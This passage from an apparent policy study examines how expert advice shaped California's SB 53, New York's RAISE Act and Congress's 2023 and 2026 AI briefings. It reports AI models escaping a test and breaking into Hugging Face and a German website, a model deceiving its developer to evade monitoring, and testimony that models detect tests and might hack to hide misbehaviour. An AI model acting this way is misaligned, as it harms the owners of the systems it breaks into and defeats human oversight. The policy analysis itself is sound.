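| Incidents | Require developers to report a narrow set of harms and let users report too | Theft of a model counts, as does loss of control that damages property | Both count only if someone dies or is hurt |
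| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting warnings about risks that break no law | All employees of large developers, and some outside contractors | Employees whose job involves serious safety risks |
| Outside checks | Encourage independent evaluation and protect evaluators from legal threats | Yearly audits from 2030 | Developers describe their use of outside evaluators |
| Scope | Do not rely on computing power alone, and keep the rules easy to update | Attorney General can change who is covered | A state department can only recommend changes |

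**Incident reporting.** The law follows the working group's basic design, requiring developers to report incidents and allowing members of the public to do so. But it covers fewer events than the July bill did. If a criminal gang stole one of the world's most capable models, the developer would have to report the theft under SB 53 only if someone died or was injured (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Under the same definition, a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts as an incident only if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

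The working group had advised starting with a tightly defined set of harms, so supporters of the narrower wording could claim to be following its advice. But the group also wanted reports to help prevent costly accidents, and requiring reports only after an injury gives less warning.

The law gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, compared with 72 hours in New York's bill. The committee's staff pointed out the gap, and Wiener agreed to a faster deadline for emergencies. Developers have 24 hours to warn an appropriate authority of an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

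**Whistleblower protection.** The working group gave the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy. Ordinary whistleblower laws often protect only reports of lawbreaking, so they may not cover an employee who reports the danger. SB 53 fills part of this gap. It protects people who tell regulators or their employer about dangers to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about violations of SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

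The main loss was that fewer people get this protection. The July bill covered all employees of large developers, as well as firms that a developer hired to help manage catastrophic risk. The final law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on the state's more general protections. The working group had left this choice open, noting that wider coverage would make companies more accountable but cost more.

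**Outside evaluation.** SB 53 kept less of the working group's advice on outside evaluation than of its other advice. The working group had named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information as key instruments for transparency. SB 53's opening findings repeat that sentence almost word for word but omit "third-party evaluations". The committee had persuaded Wiener to add yearly audits, starting in 2030 to give enough auditors time to enter the business, but the September version dropped them. The law also omits the legal protection for independent researchers that the working group had recommended.

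**Scope.** The working group warned against using computing power alone to decide which companies the rules should cover. The committee responded by adding a revenue threshold of $100 million, a figure that the AI company Anthropic had proposed nine days before the hearing. The final law raised it to $500 million for the most demanding duties. But revenue is a general measure of company size, which the working group had also cautioned against using because a small company can build a powerful model.

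It is unclear who asked for most of the September changes. Industry had a motive, and the governor could threaten another veto. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists eight opponents on 9 September, all business or technology groups, and nearly 50 supporters, including several AI safety organizations. The audits would probably have survived if the outcome had depended on the number of groups on each side.

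The Senate passed the final bill 29 to 8 and the Assembly passed it 45 to 7, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The unanimous Senate vote in May had therefore overstated support for regulating frontier AI, much as the first Illinois vote had for regulating hiring. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

### How much the working group changed

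In their letter of support, the sponsors credit the working group with the foundation of SB 53 and match four of the group's recommendations to parts of the bill. They had good reason to stress this connection, because the governor had commissioned the group's report. The letter also describes an earlier draft of the bill, so it is a poor guide to what became law.

Many of the main ideas, including safety plans, whistleblower protection, outside audits and the public computing cluster, were already in SB 1047, which predates the report, so the working group cannot have introduced Wiener to them. The group more likely influenced the rule on models that a company uses internally before releasing them. The report warned that such models might learn to evade oversight, and the July bill required companies to publish their assessments of this risk. Under the final law, large developers send summaries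 to the state's Office of Emergency Services in confidence.

The report's main effect was probably political. It gave Newsom expert advice he had requested himself, which let him sign a bill on catastrophic risk without appearing to reverse his veto. His stated objection to SB 1047's scope also applied to SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 calculations and further narrows its strictest rules with a revenue test.

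SB 53 places a much lighter burden on companies than SB 1047 would have. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53. SB 53 does not require audits or a shutdown capability, and it does not ban the release of dangerous models. Fines under SB 1047 could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model, or 30% for a repeat offence. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, those fines would have been $10 million and $30 million. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

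Newsom might have signed a bill this mild without any report, but the sequence of events suggests that experts have the most influence when they advise someone who can block a law. In 2024, campaigners who briefed only legislators got SB 1047 through both houses, but Newsom vetoed it.

### New York's RAISE Act

Assembly member Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, needed less explanation of the technology. He has a master's degree in computer science and worked for the data company Palantir before entering politics. He and state senator Andrew Gounardes got the bill through both houses in June 2025.

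California's committee staff compared the RAISE Act with SB 53 the following month. Both bills required safety plans and incident reports, but the RAISE Act had a shorter reporting deadline and fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences. The staff also described a requirement for independent audits in the RAISE Act and used it to argue for audits in California. However, their analysis links to an earlier version of the RAISE Act than the one that passed, so some of these details may have been out of date.

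Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The amendments kept the 72-hour deadline but lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. They also created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the companies.

Some of the California working group's advice probably reached New York through these amendments. Hochul could copy a compromise that the largest AI companies already had to follow, which is a kind of cue-taking between states. This also made it easier for New York to drop whatever California had dropped.

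Bores's training may have helped him write the bill and answer technical objections, but it did not keep the bill from being weakened. Such training was not essential, since Wiener, a lawyer, produced two similar bills. Both relied on outside groups that had worked on AI safety for years.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. As of late 2026, California had not yet published any of the law's yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports, which are due from January 2027, along with advice on whether to update the law's definitions. The RAISE Act is due to take effect the same month. Until then, the two laws are better evidence of what legislatures will accept than of whether the rules make AI safer.

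### What staff did with expert advice

SB 53 shows unusually clearly how a professional legislature's staff works. Within a month of the final report, the privacy committee's staff had compared it with the bill section by section, compared the bill with New York's, and drafted amendments. Wiener agreed to six main changes besides new enforcement rules. Four survived in some form: disclosure of danger thresholds, a revenue test, faster warnings in emergencies and yearly public summaries. The other two, audits and a requirement to disclose whether a company could shut down its model, were dropped.

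This supports the view that staff help outside experts to be heard. A legislature with few aides might have had nobody to turn the same report into amendments. But outside groups still sponsored the bill and supplied much of the case for it, and the staff had no power to keep a provision that the governor or industry disliked.

Idaho's legislature is much less professional than California's, and its case fits the expectation that an outsider can supply a bill's text when a legislature has few staff. But Clayton's role in Idaho was fairly similar to that of SB 53's sponsors in California. Outside groups helped shape bills in both states, and the clearer difference is that California's staff published a detailed check of the bill. Illinois fits neither pattern neatly because its 2019 bill received little scrutiny from anyone.

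California's AI industry could also explain some of the legislature's interest. At a hearing in May 2025, Bauer-Kahan said that the state was home to 32 of the 50 biggest AI companies (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025).

### The briefings behind failed bills

State legislatures introduced nearly 150 AI bills from 2019 to 2022, and Jacobson and colleagues list only 19 enacted measures. They chose their cases from these 19 because enacted bills have fuller records. They acknowledge that this leaves out cases in which party conflict stopped a bill. It also leaves out expert advice that had no effect.

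Case studies that cover only enacted laws can make expert testimony look influential when it had no effect. Suppose academics testify on 60 of 150 bills, and eight of those become law. Of the other 90 bills, 12 become law. The success rate is 13% in both groups, so the testimony made no difference. A researcher who studied only the 20 laws would still find that academics testified on eight of them, and could write a persuasive account of their influence on each.

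Studying only enacted laws can also understate experts' influence, because experts who talk a legislature out of a bad bill leave no statute to study. The defence lawyers in Idaho are a partial example, since their objections helped to remove a clause.

Most failed bills die in committee with little record, and a briefing that never leads to a bill leaves even less. SB 1047 is a useful exception. Because it failed so late, it left a record of hearings and amendments, as well as a veto message that explains some of the governor's reasons. At the 2025 hearing, Bauer-Kahan mentioned that she had talked the week before with scientists who study AI safety. That remark is the only sign of the conversation in the public transcript, which doesn't show what she did with their advice.

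Researchers could avoid much of this problem by starting with the advice. They could list every recommendation that experts make at informational hearings in several states and follow each one for two years, whether or not anyone introduces a bill. The California report suits this approach because its recommendations are public and dated. But it is an unusually favourable case, since few expert reports come at the request of the governor who will sign or veto any resulting bill.

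## Case study of expert forums and private briefings in the US Congress

US senators have twice held private sessions outside ordinary hearings to learn about AI. In 2023 they held nine closed forums on AI policy, one of which dealt with catastrophic risk. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing on the dangers of AI. By early December 2026 neither effort had led to a federal law on catastrophic risk.

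### The Insight Forums of 2023

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced the AI Insight Forums in June 2023. He meant them to supplement committee hearings, according to APS News' *Congress Scrambles to Steer AI Development* (2023). One reason was that he wanted Congress to be able to regulate AI before it caused serious problems, instead of reacting afterwards as it usually does, 6abc's *Schumer unveils new AI framework as Congress wades into regulatory space* reports. Another was that AI did not fit within any single committee's territory, according to the *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* by the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, which consisted of Schumer, another Democrat and two Republicans. A forum also lets experts argue with one another, while at a hearing each senator gets a few minutes to question the witnesses.

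The group organized three briefings for senators over the summer and began the forums in September. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates were on the guest list for the first forum, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*. Researchers, union leaders and civil rights groups also took part in the series. Later forums covered narrower subjects such as jobs, elections and national security.

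The eighth forum, in December 2023, covered risk, alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and guarding against "doomsday scenarios". Participants included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who regard loss of control as a serious danger, and Andrew Ng, who has long argued that such fears are exaggerated. Senators heard both sides, a situation the briefing experiments did not test. There seems to be no record of what senators believed before and after the forum, so it may have left them better informed or merely unsure whom to trust.

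The forums were off the record, which drew complaints from the start. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, recall objecting to this in June 2023 and still consider it a serious mistake. Closed meetings make it easier to ask basic questions, but outsiders cannot check what senators heard or trace a clause in a later bill to the person who suggested it.

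The four senators in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published their roadmap in May 2024. It recommended that Congress spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and putting safeguards around it, according to Jalonick (2024), but it contained no bill. On catastrophic risk, the group mostly asked committees to consider rules based on what AI systems can do. It also hoped that committees would keep consulting outside experts. The Washington Times (2024) reports that the Senate Rules Committee considered three bills on AI and elections the day the roadmap came out. None of the three became law.

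Schumer held the forums partly because committees were too divided to deal with AI, but the forums ended by handing the work back to the same committees. Republicans then won the Senate in November 2024, and Schumer lost control of its agenda. A House task force on AI, also set up in 2024, was similarly limited. According to FedScoop, its job was to write a report in consultation with the committees that would handle any bills.

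The eighth forum does not seem to have made a lasting impression. At a panel of American and Chinese scientists in April 2026, Sanders said the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat from AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*. He may have missed the forum, or may not have considered it a serious discussion.

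### Break-ins and warnings in 2026

The second episode began outside Congress and moved much faster.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| July | The public learned that OpenAI's models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code |
| 3 September | Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone |
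| 9 September | News broke that Sanders had invited senators to a private briefing |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down |
| 14 September | The Senate returned from its summer recess |
| 16 September | Scheduled date of the private briefing |
| 23 September | Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their bill |
| 30 September | Daniel Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee |
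| 3 November | Democrats won both chambers of Congress |

The break-ins alone did not get the attention of most members of Congress, though Sanders was an exception. On 10 August he told the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that almost every day brought a new story about their companies losing control of AI (Sanders, 2026). On 4 September Reuters revealed that OpenAI's models had also hijacked a German website in May. That day Irwin (2026) wrote in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that elected representatives were focused on other things.

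Coxon's resignation changed this within days. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he gave up his Anthropic shares when he left. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Two researchers still at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed that developers believe this. Hubinger put the chance that AI destroys humanity within ten years at more than 10%, according to *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, from the Office of Senator Gallego.

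Campaigners had been giving legislators much the same warning for years, but an insider who had given up his shares was hard to accuse of hype. Support from company heads then made the warnings harder to dismiss. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said within hours that they agreed with Amodei's call to slow down, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026).

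### The private briefing

*Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) describes the letter Sanders sent to his colleagues. In it, he pointed to Coxon's post, said Congress needed serious discussions, and offered senators an hour with three experts. They were Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists most responsible for modern AI; Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk; and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

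Stan (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that no AI company was due to speak. The first Insight Forum, by contrast, had been full of company heads. The list of speakers also did not include a prominent sceptic like Andrew Ng. Cotra's role was the most unusual because she could describe something that AI systems had actually done, whereas briefers on catastrophic risk have usually had to rely on laboratory experiments and predictions.

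The briefing took place. Three days after the scheduled date, Cirrone (2026) reported in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* that Tegmark thought concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington. Tegmark mentioned the bipartisan briefing and a conference at which Sanders and the right-wing media host Steve Bannon had appeared. He also called for an "FDA for AI", referring to the US agency that approves medicines.

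There seems to be no public list of the senators who attended, and no public account by a senator of what the experts said or whether it changed anyone's mind. "Bipartisan" could mean that 20 Republicans attended or only one. Tegmark saw the senators' reactions, but he was one of the speakers and has campaigned on the subject for years, so his account is evidence that the senators were engaged but not of much more.

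### Kokotajlo's testimony

Two weeks later Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, testified in public. He now runs the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reproduces his five-minute talk. He said that Anthropic and OpenAI plan to reach superintelligence by automating AI research, and he put the chance that they will automate it by the end of 2028 at about 50%.

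His main worry was that people would no longer be able to notice when AI systems pursue the wrong goals. He gave three reasons. AI systems increasingly recognize when they are being tested, so their good behaviour in a test shows less about how they will behave elsewhere. Their written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. And they are becoming so good at hacking that they might cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

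Kokotajlo then made two specific requests. First, he wanted far more transparency. He complained that METR, an independent evaluator, had been able to investigate only one of several OpenAI incidents and had only six days on the premises. Second, he wanted companies to use a smaller share of their computing power for AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half for it, and suggested 10% as an example.

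Legislators can act on requests like these more easily than on a probability of extinction. A senator could write a clause giving investigators access after an incident, though a limit on how a company uses its own computers would be much harder to enforce. The following month, Democratic leaders of House committees asked five AI companies to describe their security practices and report cases of AI tools acting in unintended ways. Their request resembles Kokotajlo's first one, but the break-ins alone gave them reason enough to ask.

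### What members of Congress proposed

By 11 September dozens of lawmakers from both parties were promoting new proposals to regulate AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026). Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, describes most of the other responses. These are the main proposals and where they stood in early December:

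| Proposal | Main backers | Public before 16 September? | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Kill switch" that lets a human shut down an AI system | Representatives Lieu and Moran | Yes | Still pending |
| Permanent ban on superintelligence | Sanders and Casar | Yes | Unveiled, with no sign of progress since |
| Testing for catastrophic risks and reporting them | Senators Cruz and Klobuchar | Yes | Talks stalled in September |
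| Select committee on AI | Senator Gallego and others | Yes | Under discussion for 2027 |

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had signed a statement on extinction risk well before the September warnings, so he did not need them to persuade him. His co-sponsor, the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, supports the kill switch but is more cautious about regulation generally. He responded to the alarm by writing that "we need AI to flourish" and calling for prudent policymaking. Both men can support a bill that lets people turn off a dangerous system because it does not require them to agree on how likely the danger is.

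Sanders and Casar's bill goes much further. It would ban AI superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

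Some members thought the warnings were wrong. One Democrat, the ranking member of a committee (its most senior member from the minority party), told Solender that Coxon was mistaken and that a person who brings such extreme predictions "usually undermines their credibility". The lawmaker spoke anonymously, so the comment may show what legislators think but are too polite to tell a briefer. It is only one person's opinion, but it could soon matter more because ranking Democrats are first in line to chair their committees when their party takes control in January.

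### A select committee to pool expertise

The same sceptical lawmaker supported setting up a select committee, a special panel that studies one subject. The lawmaker said it would be a "waste" for their own staff to study AI in depth when such a panel could do it for them. A select committee would make cue-taking official and give outside experts one obvious place to go. But whoever chose its members would have a great deal of influence over what other lawmakers came to believe about AI.

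Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed the committee in a letter to the Senate's leaders in September and cited Coxon's resignation as a reason. He wanted it to have subpoena power and leaders from both parties. It would examine national security, jobs, children's safety, energy and several other subjects, then recommend legislation. Lieu had privately suggested a similar panel to House Democratic leaders.

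Some members objected privately that the proposed panel might clash with existing committees over jurisdiction, the right to handle bills on a subject. Much of a committee chair's power comes from deciding which bills in their field advance, so a chair who has worked on data privacy for years will not want a new panel to take over the subject just because AI is involved. Most of Solender's sources still thought the proposal had wide support.

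A panel that can only make recommendations would avoid most of this conflict, but it would repeat the main weakness of the Insight Forums, because the existing committees would still have to turn its advice into bills. Senator Elissa Slotkin instead proposes a joint committee of both chambers, modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). The 1946 committee could send bills to the floor itself, and a new committee with that power would probably provoke stronger objections. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI* also favours a joint panel, mainly because of the danger from automated AI research.

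The idea gained support after the elections. In a letter released on 19 November, Senator Hickenlooper asked the two candidates for majority leader, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, to consider a select committee and suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Coxon and Kokotajlo had both stressed this danger, so their warnings had at least reached a senator's public letter. The next day, Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were still debating how best to establish guardrails quickly.

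### Events or briefings

The private briefing cannot have caused the surge of interest in September, because every proposal in the table was public before the briefing. Sanders had announced his ban before Coxon resigned. The briefing was partly a response to events, since Sanders's invitation cited Coxon's post. This fits the earlier finding that members ask for more expert information when an issue becomes prominent.

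IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, links Congress's interest to the AI cyberattacks. Comparing April with September supports this kind of explanation. Tegmark gave a similar warning at Sanders's panel in April, but it did not set off a comparable rush of proposals. By September, the break-ins had shown that AI systems could do real damage without anyone telling them to.

But most of Congress stayed quiet for weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and then reacted to Coxon within days. The summer recess explains little of the difference, because senators such as Gallego responded before it ended. Members may have needed someone to explain what the break-ins meant. Coxon's post was a news event, but it was also the kind of message briefers deliver, and it came from an unusually credible source. The approaching elections also gave members a reason to speak up.

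Earlier briefings may also have prepared some members to react. ControlAI and other groups had been meeting congressional offices before the summer, and a member who already understood why an AI system might escape a test would have found it easier to respond when one did. If so, briefings and events both contributed to the surge.

Records of who received a briefing, and when, would help separate these explanations. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of members who had a briefing before July spoke publicly about catastrophic risk in the spring, and 50% did so in September. Among other members, the share rose from 5% to 25%. The news would then account for an increase of about 20 percentage points in both groups, which leaves at most 10 points for the earlier briefings. The briefings' effect could be even smaller, because members who accept a briefing tend to be more interested in AI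 and might have reacted more strongly to the news anyway.

Campaign groups could solve this problem by approaching offices in random order, so that only some would already have been invited to a briefing when the next incident happened. If invited and uninvited offices then responded in the same way, the incident would probably explain most of their response. For the September briefing, researchers could start with a list of the senators who attended, then look for changes in those senators' statements and cosponsorships after 16 September that did not appear among their colleagues.

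### Why a persuaded member may not produce a law

A member can introduce a bill, but in the House the speaker largely decides whether it gets a vote. In September the speaker was Mike Johnson, a Republican, who warned that emergency regulation would make the US lose the race with China. The only AI-related vote he planned was on a narrow bill about data centres. Schumer led the Senate's minority at the time, so he could demand a classified briefing on frontier AI but could not schedule a vote on a bill.

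When Congress returned on 14 September, the House had four working days left before the elections. The Senate's most promising effort also ran out of time. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, was negotiating a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce it the following week, but by 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said the committee could not vote on the bill until the weeks between the elections and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

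Every bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will expire, including the kill switch bill and the bill to ban superintelligence. Their sponsors can reintroduce them, but the legislative process will start again from the beginning.

**Jurisdiction.** The Future of Life Institute's *The Staffer's Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) is a one-page list of the committees that deal with AI. One House subcommittee has "Artificial Intelligence" in its name, but it mainly handles courts, copyright and patents. Kokotajlo warned about superintelligence before a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. Even if its members were convinced, they would still have to persuade the Commerce Committee, where Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating.

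Members who agree that AI is dangerous can still oppose one another's bills. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, report that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the Commerce Committee talks. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical because they thought the result might let the industry police itself. The talks concerned the bill closest to being introduced, and the sceptics included some of the people who had done most to raise the alarm.

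President Donald Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He can veto any bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. Hickenlooper wrote in his letter that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. With 56, they would need four Republican votes to reach the 60 that most bills need to get past a filibuster, and 11 to reach the 67 needed to override a veto if every senator voted.

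The November elections removed some of these obstacles. Democrats will choose which bills reach the floor and will have subpoena power (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Casar wants AI executives to testify under oath. Representative Lori Trahan plans a bill that would have independent experts test leading AI models against safety standards, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control* (2026). Moran and two Democrats are launching a House caucus on AI safety and innovation, which will give outside experts a bipartisan group to brief.

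Catastrophic risk will still compete with other AI issues for Congress's time. More than half of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but that question covered both fears about the technology and anger over electricity bills. Two days after the elections, Schumer said one of his priorities was protecting consumers from the energy costs of data centres.

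Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters in a report republished by Claims Journal that Democrats could try to get around a veto by adding AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year. He also thought that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition, and that a law was much more likely than people expected.
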